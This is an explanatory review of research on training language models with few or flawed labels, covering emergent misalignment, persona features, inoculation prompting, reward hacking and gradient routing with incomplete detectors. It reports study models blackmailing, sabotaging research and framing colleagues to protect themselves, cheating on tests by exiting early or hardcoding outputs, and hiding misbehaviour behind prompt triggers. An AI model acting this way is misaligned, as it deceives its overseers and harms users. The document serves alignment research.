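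As with other consistency methods, agreement doesn't guarantee truth, since a model that answers "0" to every question agrees with itself perfectly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure. Majority-vote rewards helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. On science questions, an ordinary three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. Rewarding the model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried.

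The model's votes may be more useful for repairing labels than for replacing them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong labels that the model sometimes produces as answers from those it never produces. Training reinforces a wrong answer that the model sometimes produces, but if the model never produces it, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This fits the single-problem experiment, where the wrong label "4" did more harm than "929725".

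Their method replaces a label when the model's majority answer has stayed the same and is becoming more common. In a test with 800 problems, half of them labeled with answers the model never produced, it raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as training with only 10% wrong labels. The same group's *DE-Venus* (2026) reports better results with 10% of the labels than with all of them on some reasoning benchmarks. It uses methods that can combine trusted answers with answers inferred from the model. Such methods still depend on the correct answer usually being the model's most common one.

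### Eight problems or two thousand

To test how general these results are, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on 8 to 2,048 problems in maths, science and graph puzzles. The table shows the results of training on eight problems, measured when a model had almost stopped improving on them.

| Model | Eight training problems | Steps until training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
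|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | maths | 170 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | science | 161 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | graph puzzles | 150 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | maths | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | science | 61 | 7.3 |

When Qwen was trained on maths or science, the number of training problems made almost no difference to its results in that subject. Llama learned a set of eight problems much faster than Qwen did but improved less on other problems, and it needed at least 512 to generalize reasonably well. Qwen also struggled to generalize from a small number of graph puzzles, which rarely appear in pretraining data.

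Wrong labels had similar effects. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen kept its gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama got worse once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Yang and colleagues found more damage at lower error rates in a newer Qwen model, using fewer problems and a different kind of error, so it isn't safe to assume that models can generally tolerate 70% wrong labels.

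The models that failed still produced varied solutions. Llama's were more diverse than Qwen's, but their steps often didn't support the final answer. Llama was apparently memorizing answers and writing plausible steps before them.

To see whether preparation could fix this, Rahman and colleagues trained the Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning succeeded whether it used eight problems, labels that were 70% wrong, or majority votes. Training on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. But the preparation also used labels, because the researchers kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct, so a run on eight labels can depend on tens of thousands of earlier ones. They also used known answers to choose training problems that were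 neither too easy nor too hard.

### Why this is elicitation

Training Qwen on eight science questions raised its maths score as much as training it on eight maths problems did. As in Hase and colleagues' easy-to-hard experiments, the labels seem to have made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had.

The amount of information in a label supports the same conclusion. Before training on the wind problem, the model answered 12.7 57.8% of the time. Learning that 12.7 is correct therefore supplied −log₂ 0.578, or about 0.8 bits, and even the inexact label 12.8 supplied only 4 bits. A few bits are enough to choose among ways of answering that a model already has, such as careful working with the result in the expected place, but not enough to convey the mathematics itself.

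This fits the Occam bound, with Llama needing more labels because its pretraining favoured the intended behaviour less. The results don't show that reinforcement learning can never teach anything new, because the runs were short and the models had at most eight billion parameters. Leading developers train far larger models on a great many problems.

### Why honesty is a different case

A program that checks whether an answer equals 12.7 gives no reward for persuasive wording. For honesty, kindness or good judgement, the reward usually comes from people or from a model of their choices, so the overoptimization curves apply. More comparisons let optimization go further before quality starts to fall, but they correct only the difference between the reward model and the labels, so errors in the labels remain.

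A second difference is between the labels and what the labellers want. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments leave it out, as their gold model was right by definition. Real labellers sometimes choose an output that only looks like what they want, as when human feedback taught a robotic hand to appear to grasp a ball. As in the diamond example, more labels of that kind would only reinforce outputs that merely look right.

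Elicitation also brings out whatever a model is most ready to do. The Qwen models were evidently ready to solve maths problems correctly. Asked whether its code works, a model might be just as ready to reassure the user as to report a failure, since pretraining text is full of both. A few labels will secure honesty only if they cover cases where reassurance and honesty call for different answers. Using majority votes as labels would reinforce a misconception found in most of the training text.

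Even with perfect checking, the reward covers only the final answer. Llama earned full reward with reasoning that didn't support its conclusions. A right answer in maths is often worth having anyway, but the reward did nothing to encourage an honest account of how the model got there. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Wang, Yang and colleagues measured honesty, so their results don't show whether training on checkable answers makes a model more or less truthful about anything else.

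Trainers can check some of an agent's reports for honesty, for instance by comparing them with a log the agent can't edit. But an agent that reports accurately only where such a log exists would get the same reward as an honest one.

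## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Eight science questions were enough to raise Qwen's maths score, but science and maths are related skills. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. A model trained to write unsafe code may start praising Nazis, and one trained to give thoughtful advice may stop using blackmail in tests. According to the trait-selection hypothesis, pretraining leaves a model with many characters and traits, and a few examples then select among them, so training doesn't have to teach each behaviour separately. If that is right, a few trusted labels could produce a lot of good behaviour, or do a lot of damage if they are flawed.

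### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of the hypothesis. To predict text well, a model has to represent the people in it, including their beliefs, goals and manners. Later training refines one such character, the Assistant, and the model then writes what that character would say. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

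Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. A malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of all answers, and a conscientious one leaves one by mistake in 5%. Each insecure answer in training then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three such answers the two characters are about equally likely, and after six the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think it does somewhat more than reweight possibilities in this way.

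The hypothesis predicts that training a model on one behaviour will also encourage others that tend to accompany it in people. Training on the same replies should have a different effect if the context implies different motives for the Assistant. Training on descriptions of a behaviour should also work somewhat like training on examples of it. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

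Behaviour that spread along lines unrelated to character, such as the layout of the prompt, would count against the hypothesis. So would behaviour unlike that of any character in the training text, which models sometimes show. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the model's limited ability to portray a character. They may be right, but the hypothesis becomes harder to test if this explanation can account for a wide range of odd behaviour.

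It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona accounts for. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, so training had changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

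### A thousand examples of a helpful style

*LIMA* (2023) made an earlier, more modest claim. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and responses, mainly from question-and-answer forums and their own writing. The prompts varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

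*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) credits this work with showing that 1,000 carefully chosen pairs can be enough to align a model. It also describes later comparisons of models before and after chat training, which suggest that much of the difference is in a narrow set of stylistic words. Its own results indicate that reasoning is less superficial. This fits Rahman and colleagues' experiments, in which Llama needed extensive preparation before it could learn from eight problems.

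Good conduct also involves more than format. A model can sound helpful in ordinary conversation and still act badly when it has something to gain. Recent experiments show that thousands of demonstrations may do little to prevent this.

### Six thousand insecure programs

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each reply contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

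Two control datasets help identify the cause. One had the same requests with secure code, and training on it didn't produce broad misalignment. The other had the same insecure replies, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as teaching a class on security. This also appeared to remove the effect. Since the insecure code was unchanged, the difference must have come from the context, and one plausible reason is what the context implied about the assistant's intentions.

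Affected models still answer most questions normally. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* gives misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% for three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues reached 40% with a 14-billion-parameter model in experiments designed to produce a strong effect.

Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause broad misalignment. In another experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. They attached an unusual formatting instruction to the 90 answers. When a prompt contained that instruction, the model acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but otherwise it behaved normally. The 90 details could hardly have taught the model an ideology, but they could identify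 a person described in its earlier training data.

### Finding the features and reversing the change

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

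To look for a cause inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that are each active on only some text.

1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations while it read pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
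3. They strengthened or weakened each of these features and measured how the answers changed.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others represented sarcasm.

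Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. These results support the prediction that narrow training changes behaviour broadly through characters the model learned in pretraining.

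The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, its misalignment score was down to 0.1%. The same number of updates on correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. So 140 good examples undid most of the broad effect of 6,000 bad ones, even when they came from a different subject. The repair was incomplete, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour in a wider test were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, which suggests that its general conduct had improved more than its coding.

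### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

If every training example gives bad advice about cars, the labels fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else". In the terms used for goal misgeneralization, *q* is zero for these two rules, so which one the model learns depends on inductive bias. The broad rule is plausibly shorter because it doesn't need an exception. If the exception takes 10 bits to describe, the prior favours the broad rule by 1,024 to 1, and 6,000 examples about cars won't change that ratio.

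Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Reinforcement learning experiments also suggest this. A reward contains much less information about how to behave than a written reply does, yet Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers. They concluded that generalized misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In some of its written reasoning, the model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

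### How far the misalignment spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea that the model simply becomes an evil character. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representations of 822 test prompts were from the average representation of the harmful training prompts. After training, the model gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model, so distance predicts the harmfulness of individual answers less well than this.

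When models were instead told to act evil, or shown eight evil answers, their harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but changed the format, and reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets tested.

It is also doubtful that a single internal direction represents misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

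These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere. They fit better with a mixture of traits whose strength depends on context. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features, and that the mixture for insecure code was the most distinctive. But this looser version of the hypothesis makes weaker predictions, and it doesn't explain why a change of format matters so much.

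### Training on reasons

Developers have tried to use the same bias to spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a colleague to protect itself or its goals in 22% of trials on average.

| Further training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
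| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that explain the model's values | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens of scenarios closely resembling the test, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in the advice data. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

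Kutasov and colleagues think the model had been falling back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would act in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They then trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, without demonstrations of the test scenarios. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

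Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed more directly how documents can supply the inductive bias that determines what a model learns from ambiguous labels. They trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents about its values. In one set, the model preferred certain cheeses because it valued affordability; in the other, because it liked American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

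The same method worked on scenarios in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it. Training on documents explaining how the model should think about self-preservation, then on ordinary conversations consistent with them, reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced misalignment only to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. Models that had seen the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

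Explanations also helped models apply rules properly. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

This suits a small label budget well, because people can put most of their effort into one carefully written document and a model can turn it into millions of tokens of training text. But if the model misinterprets the document, its error will spread through that text as efficiently as the intended values would have.

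### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a bad trait in the training data from spreading. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction during training that asks for the trait, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. In a simple test, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the model was trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but often still used capitals.

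Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In the Bayesian example, the instruction brings the ratio between the two characters closer to one. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the model still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that described a coding assistant but didn't mention errors did not have this effect.

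One of the three datasets contained only unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on them also caused some misalignment, which the instruction about malice reduced. This supports the idea that the model associated the tastes with malice, even though the two have no obvious connection.

A prompt's wording can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts work better if they strongly bring out the bad trait before training, so developers can compare candidate prompts without training a model on each. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the trait in emergent misalignment experiments, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

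### When the reward is flawed

In reinforcement learning, a faulty test can supply the bad examples. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions included hints about both tricks. Training lasted only 24 updates, with four problems each. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly every time by the end, and it also became more willing to blackmail people and frame a colleague in unrelated scenarios. The model showed no such increase in runs where it never learned to cheat.

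How far reward hacking spreads seems to vary. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but didn't cause the broad misalignment they saw after training on bad advice.

When Jose and Stastny added a prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it stayed about as aligned as models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in other models, so the method isn't reliable yet.

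Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this view, defending it in debates and rating its own cheating more favourably. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't seen the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

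This seems to conflict with the cheese experiment, but Jose and Stastny offer the plausible explanation that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, and pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that similar benefits often disappeared with further training. For now, developers can't assume that a model that expresses a belief will generalize from it as intended.

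### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Adding good examples from other subjects may not remove emergent misalignment, because they contradict the rule "misbehave everywhere" but not the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like the bad examples". Dubiński and colleagues found that models often learn something like the second rule. They asked models ordinary questions with and without a cue from the harmful training data, such as an instruction to answer as a Python string.

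| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a stated educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

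The last row limits what can be concluded from the original control experiment, because the educational purpose had partly hidden the effect in GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the rate with the cue was only 0.3%. The third row is more encouraging, because later training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue present.

Inoculation can leave similar triggers behind. After training on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking. The original model did not do so when given the same instruction. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. With the same prompt in tests, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Reinforcement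 learning also uses a model's own outputs, so it may be less prone to this problem, but 11.6% is still high.

Developers can't find every trigger by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back the bad behaviour if it produces internal activations like those of the training prompt, and differently worded prompts can produce similar activations. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out that removing the inoculation instruction makes the test prompts less like the training prompts. Some of the measured benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the absence of a trigger.

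A few trusted labels can reveal this kind of misalignment if they cover the right prompts. When prompts contain the cue, 22.3% of answers are misaligned, so checking 12 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the cue, the rate is below 0.4%, and the same chance requires checking at least about 750 answers. The smaller check therefore works only if the developer thinks to include the cue, which is much harder when nobody knows which training examples were bad.

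## Limiting which parameters flagged episodes can change

Inoculation prompts change the text a model reads during training to stop a bad trait from spreading. Developers can also limit which parts of the network an example can change. In gradient routing, examples labelled as bad update only one part of the network, and developers delete that part after training. Developers are assuming that the network will store what it learns from labelled misbehaviour and from similar unlabelled misbehaviour in the same place. If so, a detector that catches only some misbehaviour could help remove the rest.

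### One masked update

For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by weights, called a mask, that depend on the example's label. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, mostly with masks of 0s and 1s. The mask affects only what the model learns from its output, not how it produces that output.

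Suppose a model's tendency to cheat depends on two parameters, *r* in the part that developers will keep and *f* in the part that they will delete. The probability of cheating is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r* + *f*)))

With *r* = −2 and *f* = 0, the model cheats 12% of the time. It then cheats and earns a reward, so training makes cheating more likely. The gradient of ln *p* is 1 − *p* for both parameters, or 0.88. With a step size of 1, the update has these effects:

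| | *r* | *f* | Cheating, complete model | Cheating after deleting *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −2 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Ordinary update | −1.12 | 0.88 | 44% | 25% |
| Routed update, with weights 0 and 2 | −2 | 1.76 | 44% | 12% |

The weight of 2 on *f* makes up for the missing change to *r*, so the complete model learns to cheat equally fast with either update. But deleting *f* undoes all of the routed update and only part of the ordinary one.

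### Why unlabelled cases may end up in the same part

Suppose more flagged episodes raise *f* to 5. The complete model then cheats 95% of the time, so 1 − *p* is only 0.05. If the detector misses the next cheating episode, there is no mask, but *r* rises by only 0.05 instead of 0.88. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Features that the network built from labelled cases also help it predict unlabelled ones, which leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

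The removable part may also receive a larger share of each update. The change to a neuron's outgoing connection is proportional to how active the neuron is, so the connections from neurons that already respond strongly to cheating change the most. If the undetected cheating doesn't activate what *f* has learned, neither effect helps and *r* gets the full 0.88.

There is good evidence for absorption in small language models. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal representations. Afterwards, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed, were among the words most closely aligned with that dimension.

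In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, routed the labelled Spanish to a small part of the network and then removed that part. In one run, 20% of the Spanish had no label. The remaining network was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

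In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared routing with filtering, which discards the labelled examples, as ways to remove knowledge of specialized subjects such as virology when only half the training data had labels. After filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. With routing, it did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Absorption would explain the difference, but they say they haven't tested this directly.

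In these experiments, the unlabelled text was much like the labelled text. Labels for misbehaviour are usually less representative, because a detector tends to miss particular kinds of it.

### A gridworld with partial oversight

Cloud and colleagues' 2024 paper also included a small reinforcement learning experiment, close to the semi-supervised setting that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and was supposed to reach the one containing a diamond. Another square contained a ghost.

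Before each episode, a separate random draw for each of the two squares decided whether it was under oversight. If the agent ended on a square under oversight, the training system received a label identifying that square. Otherwise, the system recorded only that the agent had reached one of the two. Whether an episode had a label therefore depended on what the agent did. The agent could also see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

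The agent's network had two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. The agent earned the same reward for reaching either of two squares. A labelled episode updated only the module for the square that the agent had reached, and trained the gate to use that module. Unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers switched off the module for the ghost square.

They compared this with two simpler methods. One used every episode, with a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching the diamond, or for reaching the ghost without oversight. That agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight, but to go to it when unobserved if the ghost was closer than the diamond. The other method discarded the unlabelled episodes. With oversight below 40%, its agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

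The shortage of labels alone did not cause this failure. Training instead on only a random sample of episodes, with full labels wherever the agent ended up, eventually worked. At 10% oversight, this needed three to four times as many steps as routing to reach the same performance, but its final performance was higher. The routed agent no longer sought the ghost, but it still walked onto the ghost's square when that was on the shortest path to the diamond.

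With 5% oversight, routing did about as well as the two simpler methods with 30%. However, the agent trained on every episode got worse late in training, and when stopped early, it was roughly as good as the routed agent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that discarding unlabelled episodes can fail than that routing is the best alternative.

### Why penalties from an incomplete detector can mislead

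The most obvious use of a detector is to lower the reward for flagged episodes. This can work well when the detector is complete. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used the true reward to identify reward hacking, and penalties reduced the hacking to below 20% while preserving legitimate performance.

Penalising the cheating that a detector catches can also strengthen the reinforcement of cheating that it misses. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which four are detected cheating, one is undetected cheating and three are honest failures. Each cheating attempt earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. Under the formula from the single-problem maths experiment, which compares each reward with the group's average, the undetected cheating attempt gets a weight of +0.77. If a penalty lowers the reward for detected cheating to −1, that weight rises to +1.98.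 The weight on each honest failure also rises, from −1.29 to +0.54, but training still reinforces undetected cheating most.

The pattern of a detector's errors can matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports experiments with a four-billion-parameter model in which simulated detectors with random errors did at least as well as realistic detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. Realistic errors, unlike random ones, follow a pattern that a model can learn, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Better-designed detectors helped considerably, but no method eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

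### Two adapters and an anchor environment

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to use an incomplete detector without changing the task reward. The method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes a pretrained model and adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. After training, developers keep one adapter and remove the other. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the two together increase the parameter count by about 0.7%.

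Each training step has four parts.

1. The model attempts the target task with both adapters switched on, and the detector flags some of the episodes.
2. Unflagged episodes update both adapters with a weight of 1.
3. Flagged episodes update only the removable adapter, with a weight of 2.
4. The model also attempts problems from an anchor environment, a similar task in which it can't cheat. Only the kept adapter is switched on for these problems, and only that adapter learns from them.

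The weight of 2 has the same purpose as in the example with *r* and *f*. Without it, the complete model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, so the detector would indirectly penalise the behaviour it flags.

GRAFT includes only the unflagged episodes in the group average reward. Flagged episodes tend to have high rewards, so including them would give the unflagged episodes mostly negative weights. The standard optimizer also rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size. This would largely cancel the weights of 0 and 2, so GRAFT measures that size as if there were no routing.

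The anchor environment trains the kept adapter to work alone. Cloud and colleagues had warned that deleting one module can leave another controlling the model's behavior in situations it never handled in training.

### The main comparison

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the environment built by Khalifa and colleagues, where the model has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target and return its answer as code. The model can exploit the reward in several ways. The detector caught every case of one form of cheating and no cases of the others. The anchor environment consisted of ordinary programming problems.

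| Model | Episodes with reward hacking of any form |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained without using the detector | most |
| Trained with a penalty on flagged episodes | about 26% |
| Trained with two adapters but no routing, then one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before removing the adapter | up to 38%, in the detected form |
| GRAFT, after removing the adapter | near zero |

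The penalty eliminated the detected form of cheating, but the model learned another form instead, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer would not have seen this from the visible reward and the detector's flags. When Ward and colleagues used only those two signals to choose the best model trained without GRAFT, they picked a penalized model that cheated on 28% of episodes.

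On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems after GRAFT than before reinforcement learning. The paper's appendix gives a slightly larger gain of 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%, and a remaining cheating rate of 1.6%. The best alternatives had similar solve rates.

Training two adapters without routing gave the same solve rate, so routing accounts for the drop in cheating but not the improvement in solving problems. Training on the anchor problems alone taught no cheating but improved the solve rate only slightly. Inoculation prompting left some cheating in the main experiment, but it matched GRAFT on both cheating and solve rate in a variant where the model could cheat on only half the problems.

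### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and the reward included a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The detector recognized only three of them. Models trained with penalties learned to use the fourth word consistently. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less reward hacking than any other method they tested. On average, it also improved task performance over the starting model, though often by less than penalties did.

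The toy experiments had no separate anchor environment. Instead, the kept adapter trained alone on the same task, with a penalty for flagged episodes. The experiments therefore test routing combined with a fairly small amount of penalty training.

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models attempting multi-step coding tasks. Half the recordings contained reward hacking, but only a random fifth of those were labelled. About 44% of the unlabelled recordings, which updated both adapters, therefore contained reward hacking. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for ways to cheat.

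With the prompt, the GRAFT model cheated in none of 99 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and a model trained with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT solved as many tasks correctly as perfect filtering did. The result shows how thoroughly the method can remove a tendency, though Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores explicit instructions isn't always desirable.

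Without the prompt, the differences were small. Most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

### What the detector has to catch

Routing needs some flagged examples, but it can still work when the detector misses most cases. In the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues reduced the share of detectable cheating that was flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every level, GRAFT left less cheating than penalties did, and even at 10% it often reduced cheating substantially. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to separate the two adapters without labelled episodes, using directions in the model's internal representations. This method suppressed about 63% of reward hacking, whereas methods with labels suppress nearly all of it.

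The flagged cheating must also resemble the unflagged cheating and be common enough to learn from. In an arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues changed the detector to catch the forms of cheating it had missed and miss the form it had caught. The GRAFT model then cheated about 60% of the time. About 12% of the starting model's answers had used the originally detected form, and about 3% had used only the other forms, so the changed detector probably caught too few examples. GRAFT still worked after the same swap in two other tasks, where the detector caught a substantial share of the cheating.

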